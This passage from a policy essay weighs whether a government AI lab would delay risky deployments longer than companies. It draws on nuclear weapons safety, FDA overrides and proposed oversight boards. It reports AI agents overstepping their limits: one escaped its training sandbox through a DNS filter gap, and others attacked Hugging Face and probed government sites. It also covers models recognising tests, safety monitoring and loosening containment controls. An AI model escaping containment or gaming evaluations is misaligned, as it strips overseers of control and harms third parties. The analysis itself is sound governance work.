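The speed at which these devices spread depended on which weapons the engineers could block. Bob Peurifoy, who took charge of weapon development at Sandia in 1973, required the devices in every new design, and he and a colleague refused to sign the release of new weapons without them. The first bombs with the devices entered service in the mid-1970s.

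Sandia had no such power over weapons that the armed services already held. In 1974 Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, urged the AEC to modify or retire many of them. Other managers at Sandia objected that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that modifications would take money from research. Some also worried that modifying the weapons would look like admitting the laboratory had made mistakes. The government did not begin modifying the old weapons until 1984.

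The most detailed official account is the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written by a panel of three physicists chaired by Sidney Drell. At the start of 1990, 52% of American nuclear weapons had the safety devices that Sandia had developed 18 years earlier. Only 25% had a newer explosive that was much less likely to go off in a crash or fire.

The panel also explained why the military's own reviewers had not moved faster. The armed service that used a weapon always chaired the two main groups that reviewed its safety, and most of their members reported to that service. A one-star admiral chaired a newer safety committee, but some of its members had two stars, so he would have risked his career by pressing a safety complaint against them.

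Accepting a safer weapon meant giving up some military performance. The newer, safer explosive had only about two-thirds of the energy of the old one, pound for pound, so a warhead that used it had to be bigger and heavier. In 1983 the Navy rejected it for the Trident II missile. The House Armed Services Committee's panel estimated that with the safer explosive the missile would have lost perhaps 10% of its range, or one of its eight warheads, or some explosive power. Officials judged the safety benefit minor because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places. The panel thought that judgment had become less certain, because newer computer models showed that earlier models had underestimated the danger from some warheads.

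The worst case was the SRAM-A, a missile that bombers carried while on alert, ready to take off. Engineers had warned about it since 1974, mainly because a fire could break out when crews practised starting the engines. Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn in 1989, and Glenn took the matter to the energy secretary. The *Washington Post* published the concerns in spring 1990, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert that June.

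Publicity probably helped, but the Cold War was also ending, so Cheney was giving up less than his predecessors would have. By the mid-1990s the government had dealt with most of the panel's concerns by retiring old weapons and changing how crews handled the rest, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*. This outcome only partly supports those who had wanted to wait for retirements, because many of the weapons had stayed in use for well over a decade and nobody in 1974 could have counted on the Soviet Union collapsing.

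None of the accidents involving American nuclear weapons has caused a nuclear explosion. At least 31 serious accidents happened from 1950 to 1968. By the rule used earlier for AI tests, 31 accidents without an explosion show with 95% confidence only that the chance of an explosion per accident was below about 9%, while the Pentagon's limit was one in a million. A leader who wants to keep an unsafe system in service can therefore cite a perfect record long before it is good evidence of safety.

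### Whether secrecy or power explains more

| Programme | Reviewers' position | Power over the decision | Secrecy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC reactors | Outside experts and agency staff | Advice | Partial | Commissioners overrode doubts in 1956, and the agency withheld test results in 1971 |
| Missile defence | Separate Pentagon office | Advice | Low | Fielded before realistic tests |
| Naval reactors | Inside the developer | Could refuse | High | Review held |
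| SUBSAFE | Separate from project managers, but inside the Navy | Could refuse | High | Review held for certified submarines |
| New nuclear weapons | Laboratory engineers | Could refuse to sign | High | Safety devices within about five years |
| Existing nuclear weapons | The same engineers, and groups led by the military | Advice | High | Half still without the devices after 18 years |

Neither secrecy nor the reviewers' independence explains these results on its own. Three of the most secret programmes took safety seriously, at least for new equipment, while the most open one deployed an unproven system. The AEC's outside experts were more independent of the developer than Rickover's staff were, but the commissioners could approve a reactor over the experts' objections.

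The reviewers' power to refuse fits the cases better. In every case where leaders went ahead against advice, they did not need the reviewers' agreement. The nuclear weapons case provides the best evidence because the same engineers, working under the same secrecy in the same arms race, succeeded quickly where their signature was required and slowly where they could only advise. The comparison is imperfect because putting a device in a new weapon is cheaper than modifying thousands of old ones.

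Independent safety reviewers probably matter more when the developer has little to lose from a failure. The Navy would lose a ship and its crew, so its own engineers had good reasons to refuse approval. The AEC expected a delay to hurt it long before an accident did. A state AI lab could be in the AEC's position, especially if the president judged it by whether it was ahead of China.

Secrecy seems to make bad decisions last longer. The dispute over Fermi 1 became public within months because a commissioner spoke to Congress, and legislators changed the law the next year. The concerns about SRAM-A stayed mostly inside the government for 16 years. Engineers at Sandia briefed thousands of people with security clearance during that time, but few of them had both the authority to remove the missile and a reason to do it.

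These five programmes can't prove any of this. Historians and investigators wrote about them because they had gone notably well or badly, and anyone choosing which ones to compare already knows how they ended. Two of the five, naval reactors and SUBSAFE, gave reviewers a firm power to refuse and had clearly good results. Even if that power made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that the two programmes with it were also the two that succeeded, and anyone who tries several explanations is likely to find one that fits.

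The good results could also have helped reviewers keep their power, since leaders have less reason to take it away when a programme has a strong safety record. SUBSAFE's reviewers gained their power after a disaster that killed 129 people, and a lab working on a new technology may not have had such a disaster yet.

Some failures may also still be secret. Outsiders learned about SRAM-A because engineers persisted for years and a newspaper published their concerns. If leaders of another programme overruled their reviewers and nothing went wrong, the records may still be classified. Records of cases where a reviewer said no and the leader accepted it may be classified too.

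## Reasons a state AI lab might wait longer than a company

If the government doesn't build frontier AI, companies will, and they have their own reasons to hurry. Their executives hear the same warnings about China that officials do, and they also face pressure from customers, investors and American competitors. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* described AI development in commercial, national and human terms, and acknowledged that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems.

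The fair comparison for a state lab under race framing is therefore with companies that face both race framing and commercial pressure, not with a company that has all the time it wants. In the release inequality, moving the work into government would remove lost sales from the cost of delay, but it could raise the value leaders put on staying ahead of China.

### The argument for a government project

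In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who called the hope of a safety treaty fanciful, made the best-known case for a government AI project. In "The Project," chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have one in some form by 2027 or 2028, whether people liked it or not. He expects that officials won't need to seize the labs because the companies will merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture, which would work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon.

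On safety, he argues that a country that is ahead has room to slow down, but only if someone can make that decision. Companies have "all the usual commercial incentives", so competition could push all of them through the most dangerous period, when AI rapidly builds better AI. America may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety problems during that period. A single project could do this without the agreement that separate companies would need, because a company that slowed down alone could lose its place to another.

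Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation changed every week. He would also rather rely on courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders than on AI labs' special governance structures, which he says collapsed the first time they were tested.

Aschenbrenner is less sure how a government project would settle a dispute about safety. In his example, the safety measurements look ambiguous, and delaying the next training run by three months would give more confidence. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He doesn't say what the project should do. He isn't confident it would handle such choices well, but he thinks leaving them to startups is close to "praying for the best".

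In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) draw on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and intelligence professionals, to explore how such a project could work. They conclude that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, so America has no lead to lose until it secures the labs. They also argue that the government would have to fund research on controlling superintelligence because the market doesn't pay for it. By their account, companies mostly use today's control techniques to protect their brands, for example by stopping models from saying anything controversial.

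But Harris and Harris accept much of the critics' case. They write that "geostrategic competition will put pressure on the project to deploy these systems quickly", potentially before anyone has solved the problems of control and deception. They also expect people under this pressure to be tempted by superficial fixes. Although they see great promise in a national project, they don't expect government ownership to remove the pressure.

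### Revenue and customers

A company that holds back a finished model gives up sales, while a state lab could rely on funding from Congress. But the state lab would still have customers in the intelligence agencies and the military, which could want a model as urgently as any business does and answer to the same president as the lab. Harris and Harris want the project to disrupt rival countries' AI programmes, and they say that new capabilities that can give America more time should go quickly into those operations. They add that the project might choose to loosen the controls that contain an AI system so that the system can support cyberattacks.

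A state lab might still have private investors. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers full nationalisation very unlikely, because buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. He expects a partnership in which companies can profit from frontier AI, and Aschenbrenner's joint venture would probably have private owners too. Those owners would lose money if a release were delayed, so the argument from revenue applies fully only to a lab that the government pays for and owns outright.

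### Domestic competitors

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson describe Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) as a rough research note. In it, they agree that merging into a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could compete with each other, and regulation could slow separate companies down without merging them.

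Competition can also make companies more careful. They have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research and build safer products, as long as customers want safety and can recognise it. A single project would lose this incentive along with the incentive to rush.

Events in 2026 partly support both views. In August OpenAI slowed part of its training, while Anthropic said it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two on different release timetables just as both prepared to go public. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with other labs, but that agreement might be difficult.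 Aschenbrenner expected this problem, and a merger would solve it.

On the other hand, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the companies were arguing in public about whose safeguards were better and had signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* was calling for collective action by the labs and for government measures to change their incentives. If governments took such measures, companies could slow down together without becoming a state lab.

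### A larger lead

Merging the companies would pool their chips, which could speed up American AI development. Hadshar and Davidson point out that the speed-up could reduce racing, because a country that is further ahead has more time to stop later.

Suppose American companies are 18 months from some dangerous level of capability and China is 24 months from it, so the American lead is six months. If pooling the companies' chips in a state project cuts the American time by a third, to 12 months, the lead doubles to a year. The project could then use six months for safety work and still finish six months ahead. But China might respond by merging its own projects. If that cuts its time by a quarter, to 18 months, the lead is back to six months. If bureaucracy then delays the American project by three months, its lead is only three months, half what the companies had.

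Forethought says the lead could also shrink because fewer projects might mean fewer new ideas, or because China might try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Hadshar and Davidson call a merger's overall effect on racing with China unclear. Their best guess is that racing would get worse, because China would speed up and try harder to steal the models.

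They also warn that a bigger lead may not make leaders more willing to use it to slow down. If the government created the project partly to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment could be politically harder, even with more time available. An official who asked for a six-month delay would be asking the president to give up some of the lead the project was meant to secure.

Trump's remarks in September 2026 fit this warning. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes him as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because "we're leading China by a lot, and we're going to keep it that way". Aschenbrenner wants America to have a large lead so that it can give some of it up to be careful, but Trump cited the lead as a reason not to slow down. He was speaking about the whole industry, and he had just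 agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, so he might respond differently to a specific warning from his own lab. But there is little sign so far that he thinks the lead gives the United States time to be careful.

### Protection against theft

Delaying a model's release is less useful if the model is stolen. If China copies the weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned), China can run the same system without review while American reviewers are still testing it. Aschenbrenner thinks this would make the private labs' precautions pointless.

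A government could protect a model better than a company could. Belfield cites a RAND scale of five security levels, the top two of which are meant to withstand determined states. No company had reached the third level when he wrote in 2024. A state lab could vet its staff, restrict their travel and make them work in windowless secure rooms. Some security measures, such as refusing to hire foreigners, might be illegal for a company acting on its own.

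Forethought objects that the government could help or require several companies to reach the same security standard, and that a single national project would be a more attractive target, so China might attack it earlier and with greater resources. The additional attacks could offset the project's stronger security. According to Belfield, strict security would also drive away some researchers and slow down the rest, which would reduce the lead it was meant to protect.

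### Intelligence about the rival

A company mostly has to guess how far China has got, while a state lab could ask the intelligence agencies. Harris and Harris recommend collecting much more intelligence on Chinese research into AI capabilities and control. If that intelligence showed that China was two years behind, the lab could give its reviewers an extra month.

The Cold War is a reason for caution about assuming that a state lab would wait longer. American officials feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and Belfield counts both among the panics that encouraged arms races. He blames them partly on secrecy, which kept people from checking the facts or debating the options. A few officials relying on a secret, mistaken estimate of a rival's progress could rush more than a company that knows its own estimate is a guess.

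Even accurate intelligence would give the lab a reason to wait only while China was far behind. If it showed that China was close, the lab would have more reason to hurry, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

### Fear of blame

Officials usually get more blame for a disaster they approved than for a benefit that arrived late, so they might be slower than executives to release something risky. Executives may also have less to fear. One former OpenAI researcher, who stressed that he was guessing, told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders probably expected only a minor penalty for poor security, but would lose "all their power and chance at glory" if stronger security made them fall behind.

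In a race, officials have to worry that voters could blame them for letting China win, as well as for an accident at their own lab. They probably worry more about whichever failure the public is more likely to discover. A model's misbehaviour inside a classified lab might stay secret for years, while a Chinese breakthrough could be in the news the same day. Admiral Rickover's reactor programme, by contrast, would have struggled to hide a serious accident.

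Governments are also often slow for reasons unrelated to safety. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merged project to be more bureaucratic than a company. The bureaucracy could delay a release, but it could equally delay the tests while the release date stays fixed, as happened with missile defence in 2004. The lab could then deploy before its reviewers have finished.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

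On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the live internet during a training task that should have used a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter on the domain name system, the internet's address book, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, though the wider halt became public around 25 September.

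On 28 September, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

This was OpenAI's second halt in three months. In July its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI wrote that meeping its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as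 running the models themselves. OpenAI accepted this expense and delay while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and a close competitor wasn't pausing.

The September pause was probably possible partly because OpenAI had a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough. It assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the agent got out, a written assumption turned out to be false, so nobody had to prove that the model was dangerous in general. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

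OpenAI had also announced rules in August that give staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert about a model's behaviour is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the training run immediately, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. It isn't clear that this rule triggered the September pause, but it shows that the company had already accepted stopping as the normal response to doubt.

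The company's leaders also wanted to slow down. Altman had publicly called for the industry to slow down, and there is no public sign that he resisted the pause. The episode therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's safety staff could have stopped a chief executive who wanted to continue. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume.

Outsiders added to the pressure. Former researchers' warnings had spread widely, some employees had resigned, and lawmakers were asking questions. Condon reports that the AI evaluator Transluce said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into an Education Department website. If the lab had been classified, few of these people would have known anything was wrong.

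Finally, OpenAI may have lost few sales by holding back the next version for a few weeks. It could keep earning money from GPT-6 Astra, which it had already launched and which was so popular that in September the company stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it lacked computing power.

However, OpenAI stopped only after its agents had escaped their restrictions, and a more careful developer might have found the gaps first. By November it was monitoring all internal use of its models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, but it had not done so before the Hugging Face attack.

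A state lab should also be compared with all the American frontier companies it would replace, including the least careful. If four companies each have a 15% chance of deploying a dangerous model too early, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 48%. A state lab could have a 45% chance of making that mistake, three times that of any one company, and still be slightly safer than the four together. This is the best argument for consolidation, though it is weaker if regulation can restrain the least careful company, or if the state lab's more powerful model would do more damage.

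### A project with allies

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. His main model is the F-35 fighter, which America leads and its allies help to pay for. He ranks this option against the two alternatives, with 1 as the best:

| | Private companies | One government | US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: deploys only after rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
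| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield thinks a government would test more carefully than companies do, because companies don't bear all the harm they cause. But he also expects a purely national project to do more than private companies would to frighten other countries into racing. These rankings are his own judgments, which he presents as a contribution to a debate.

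He expects the allied project to race less for two main reasons. The allies control much of the chip supply chain, including the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC, so together with America they would have a clear lead. Several governments would have to discuss the evidence, so it would be harder for one leader to make a very risky decision alone. China might also worry less about a surprise attack, since it would be hard to persuade several countries to join one in secret.

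The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions and the allies to be content with notice or consultation. An ally that objected to a release could complain or leave. Leaving would hurt the project if the ally supplied essential equipment, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence against China and might not risk it. Shared voting would restrain a president more. Belfield worries that it would cause gridlock, but some gridlock would help a reviewer who wants more time.

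Aschenbrenner also wants a coalition, and one of his models for it is the Quebec Agreement. In that secret wartime pact, Roosevelt and Churchill promised not to use nuclear weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. A similar promise about AI would give an ally a veto over some deployments. But Belfield notes that America excluded Britain from decisions about the bomb and denied it access after the war. An ally would need something America couldn't do without, such as chipmaking machines, to make the promise last.

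### When each side would be right

A state lab could wait longer than a company if the American lead were long and China couldn't shorten it in response. Hadshar and Davidson accept that this could happen, either because China lacks the chips to compete or because the American merger goes surprisingly well. The case for a state lab would also be stronger if governments failed to regulate the companies, since the least careful one would then set the pace. Even then, the state lab's leaders would have to be willing to use their lead to delay deployment. They would find that easier if they had founded the project to make AI safe rather than chiefly to beat China.

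Companies would wait longer than a state lab if the lead were narrow, or if the state lab's first task were to build new weapons for the military and intelligence agencies, but only if the companies also stayed exposed to outside evaluators, regulators and a public that can punish them for an accident. Forethought argues that the gap between good and bad versions of either arrangement is much larger than the gap between the two.

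The length of the delay also matters. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than two weeks, which its investors could tolerate. If reviewers asked for a year, a company might run out of money or lose its market to a competitor. A state lab that was two years ahead of China could wait that long if the president agreed.

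## Rules that would make a reviewer harder to overrule

Congress could write rules for a state lab that don't depend on the president's willingness to wait. Some would make overriding a reviewer unlawful, while others would only ensure that someone outside the lab finds out about it. No rule can make an override physically impossible while the people who want it control the building, the staff and the model.

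Hastings-Woodhouse offers a detailed set of such rules without taking a position on whether the government should build a lab at all.

### A board that has to say yes

In this design, Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts whose approval the lab would legally need before starting to train a large model, moving from the first stage of training to later ones, letting its own staff use the model, or giving the model access to new systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, and the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board accepted it. Otherwise the lab would have to wait, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

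One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. If an AI board with that party limit needed four votes out of five, the president's party couldn't supply them all. But the nuclear board can only make recommendations, which the department must answer and may reject. Hastings-Woodhouse wants binding decisions, like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

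A board whose decisions were binding might have stopped the authorization of hydroxychloroquine in March 2020, because officials would have had to persuade several experts that minimal data were enough. It would have made less difference in 2021, when the dispute was about timing and a board would probably have approved the vaccine in the end. A law that protected the reviewers' time as well as their conclusions would have to let the board decide when it was ready to vote.

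The design also makes it easier to stop work than to restart it. Any member of the technical staff who suspected imminent danger could halt a training run through a designated colleague. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, partly to guard against sabotage. The president could also order a halt, but the board would decide whether to resume training.

### Standards fixed in advance

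Hastings-Woodhouse would also have the lab define "intolerable risk thresholds" and pause whenever a model crossed one, until effective protections were in place. One such threshold would be the ability to guide an amateur through making and using a biological weapon. Crossing a lower threshold would trigger a report to the lab's leaders, giving them some warning before a pause became compulsory.

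A single government project could supposedly keep to such thresholds more easily than competing companies can. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. But a state lab's leaders could ask for the same exception in case China was getting ahead. If they got it, a president could bypass the threshold by convincing the board that China was close, whatever the safety tests had found.

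Precise thresholds would also settle some arguments about test results. Take the earlier example, in which a model passed 1,000 tests but recognised 900 of them as tests. Suppose the lab had agreed beforehand that it must be 95% confident of a dangerous-action rate below 1%, counting only tests the model didn't recognise. The model would fail, because 100 usable tests with no dangerous action can only show with that confidence that the rate is below about 3%. It would need about 300 such tests to pass, and the secretary could no longer rely on the 900 it recognised. This works only if reviewers can tell which tests the model recognised.

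Putting a standard into a statute would stop the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board from waiving it. But precision matters at least as much. The FDA's two-month rule held even though it was only guidance, whereas the vaguer statutory standard, "may be effective", did not. Krause thinks the emergency standard is open to political manipulation and too broad to show the public how rigorous a review was, but he would keep it because a pandemic calls for flexibility.

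Congress would struggle to write precise tests for AI that didn't soon go out of date. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a lab that followed the rules would probably have to pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question how a US national project could recognise that its strategy was too dangerous. Congress might do better to legislate the procedure instead. It could require the board to set its pass marks before training starts, send them to the relevant committees, and not change them once the results come in.

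### Outside experts and dissent channels

Krause proposes a simpler rule for the FDA, under which a senior leader could overrule the review team's scientific judgment only if a panel of outside experts agreed. He thinks a leader should not find this requirement difficult to meet. He also thinks internal appeals are too deferential to work, and that the dispute over eteplirsen, the muscular dystrophy drug, revealed the "toothlessness" of the FDA's policy on scientific disagreements.

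His rule could have blocked eteplirsen's approval, because the advisory committee had sided with the reviewers. It probably would not have applied to hydroxychloroquine, because nobody formally overruled a review team. Marks could also have avoided the rule in 2021 by saying his dispute with Gruber was about staffing and speed, not science.

A dissent channel would let the reviewer start the process. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a state lab's channel to resolve the dispute, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's is meant to do, whereas some agencies' channels only inform leaders that an employee disagrees. At the commission, three people, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, review the complaint, and the employee can appeal. In a state lab, a representative could argue the case so that the dissenter stayed anonymous.

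Anonymity would not have helped Gruber, whose superiors already had her memo and took the review away from her four days later. A panel could have helped only if it could suspend the takeover of her review while it considered the case. In a state lab, the equivalent would be a ban on deploying the model until the panel had ruled, with a deadline so that one objection couldn't delay the project indefinitely.

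Outside experts with security clearances could review a classified model, but they would also need control over what evidence they see. According to Krause, when Marks took over the FDA committee's 2021 meeting on boosters, he invited Israeli researchers to present data that the committee had not received in advance and the vaccines office had not been able to review. Later work showed that the data were misleading, because the people who got boosters had been much healthier than those who didn't. The data did not sway the committee, but its members could also read the published research. A panel reviewing a secret model might know only what the lab chose to show it, so the law should let members see the raw test results and call their own witnesses.

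### Written reasons and separate estimates

Krause told Congress that officials who overrule reviewers usually give only perfunctory reasons. He wants the FDA to publish an explanation for each emergency authorization of why the product meets every condition and why it falls short of full approval. The hydroxychloroquine authorization cited no data that the agency had reviewed. If someone had had to write out and sign the case for it, the weakness of that case would have been obvious, and the FDA might have refused to authorize the drug.

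A classified lab couldn't publish its reasons for overruling a reviewer, but the law could require it to send them to members of Congress with clearance. The notice would be most useful before deployment, while the members could still object. It should include a statement by the reviewers, because otherwise the secretary would describe both sides of the argument.

Congress would have to define an override broadly. A rule that covered only rejected findings would have produced no notice in 2021, because nobody rejected a finding. The definition should include replacing the people who manage a review, shortening their timetable and waiving a test.

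Even then, some members who received the notice might favour the override. Senator Ron Johnson lobbied for hydroxychloroquine in 2020, and Congress kept paying for missile defence after its own auditors had listed the missing tests. Members who objected could question the secretary or try to cut the lab's budget, but they couldn't tell voters why.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving different people responsibility for different estimates, which would make it harder to disguise the reasons for an override. A risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint but have no say in what to do about it. The idea draws on a 1983 report by the National Research Council, which warned that judgments about how much risk to accept can distort estimates of how much risk there is. The report did not recommend separate staff for the two jobs, because the two groups might communicate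 less, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes of AGI justify the separation.

An intelligence body separate from the model's builders would track China's progress, so that the builders couldn't exaggerate it to justify going faster. In the release inequality, the risk-monitoring team would estimate r0 and r1, and the intelligence body would help estimate q. Leaders could still insist that V, the loss if China gets ahead, was enormous. But they would have to defend that claim directly, because they couldn't get the same answer by adjusting the other numbers.

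Separate estimates would not have stopped Hahn from misreporting the plasma figure in 2020, but outside scientists caught the mistake at once. To catch a similar mistake about a secret model, cleared members of Congress would need the team's original report.

### Independence from the department

Hahn suggested that the FDA might need independence from the health department. If it had been independent in 2020, Mark Meadows could not have turned to the health secretary to authorize hydroxychloroquine after the FDA refused.

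But much of the pressure came from the White House, which could still have called the commissioner and held up the vaccine guidance. Independence would not have helped Gruber and Krause, who lost to their own superiors at the FDA, and it might have left them with fewer people to appeal to. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't stop the president from firing the head of an independent FDA.

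For a state lab, the same idea would mean putting the reviewers in a different department from the builders. A secretary who wanted to announce a success would then have no authority over the reviewers, though the president would still be in charge of both departments.

### Whether the 2026 bills would reach a state lab

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models:

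- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it would rely on independent organisations to test models.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. The commerce secretary could block a release.

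The SAFE AI Act's rule on internal deployment would be especially important for a state lab, which might never release a model to the public. But the sponsors had companies in mind. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Earlier drafts show how the rules could fail to cover a government lab. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act, which defined a frontier developer as one with gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A lab funded by Congress might have no revenue in this sense, though its contractors probably would. The July version of the FRONTIER Act excluded "lawful federal activity" from its definition of catastrophic risk, according to the Office of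 Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If the November revision keeps that exclusion, a government lab could argue that the most important duties don't apply to its work.

Enforcement would be awkward even if a bill did cover the lab. The SAFE AI Act's civil penalties would hurt a company, but fining a federal department mostly moves public money between accounts. The commerce secretary would have to block a project run by another member of the cabinet, and the president could tell them how to settle it. The technical staff would not be independent either. Under the June draft, the commerce secretary would appoint the director of the government's AI testing centre, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

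The testing centre would also need enough staff. In a critique of a different proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a review requirement is only as strong as the centre's ability to keep up with every frontier release.

Sponsors could close the gap by naming federal agencies as developers and giving a board the power to block their models. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and a statute could require the same of a state lab.

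Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately to halt a model. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override the veto.

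### Objections to a reviewer with the last word

An unelected safety board could stop a programme that the president and Congress both wanted, and voters could not remove its members. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to limit this problem by confining the board to technical safety and leaving strategy to others, but admits there is no clear line between the two. How much risk to accept when China is close is partly a question of values, which technical experts have no special claim to answer.

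The board could also be wrong. Suppose each of five members has a 20% chance of misjudging a model, independently of the others. The voting rule then determines which mistakes the board makes:

| Votes needed to approve | Chance of approving an unsafe model | Chance of rejecting a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |

A supermajority makes dangerous approvals much rarer, but the board would reject a safe model about a quarter of the time. That may be worthwhile when a rejection delays deployment by a few weeks, but it wouldn't be if the model were needed to defend hospitals and power stations against a cyberattack already under way. Real members would see the same evidence and often make the same mistakes, so a supermajority would catch fewer errors than it does in the table.

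One compromise is to let the president overrule the board in an emergency. The president would have to sign the order personally, limit it to a particular use and give Congress written reasons. The order would expire after perhaps 30 days unless the board agreed to extend it. An expiry date matters because, as Krause observed of the FDA, it is almost impossible to change course once an overruling official has approved a product.

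Race framing seriously threatens this compromise. A president who thinks the whole contest with China is an emergency could sign a new order every month, and the exception would become the normal way to deploy a model. Requiring Congress to approve any renewal would help, unless its members also saw the contest as an emergency.

A president might also ignore the rules, or obey them in a way that defeats their purpose, such as by leaving the board's seats empty. If the law forbids deployment without the board's approval, the lab can't deploy while the board is empty. But if the law lets a project go ahead whenever the board misses a deadline, every project could go ahead without review.

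If the president ordered an unlawful deployment, the case might never reach a court, because anyone with grounds to sue would probably not know that the model existed. Much would then depend on whether the staff complied. A statute would give engineers a lawful reason to refuse, and Congress could bar the lab from spending money on an unapproved model, so that finance officials would also have to break the law to carry out the order.

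These rules wouldn't stop a president who could find enough people willing to help break them. But leaders usually don't need to break the law to overrule a reviewer. The takeover of the Pfizer review was lawful, and a law against it might have prevented it.
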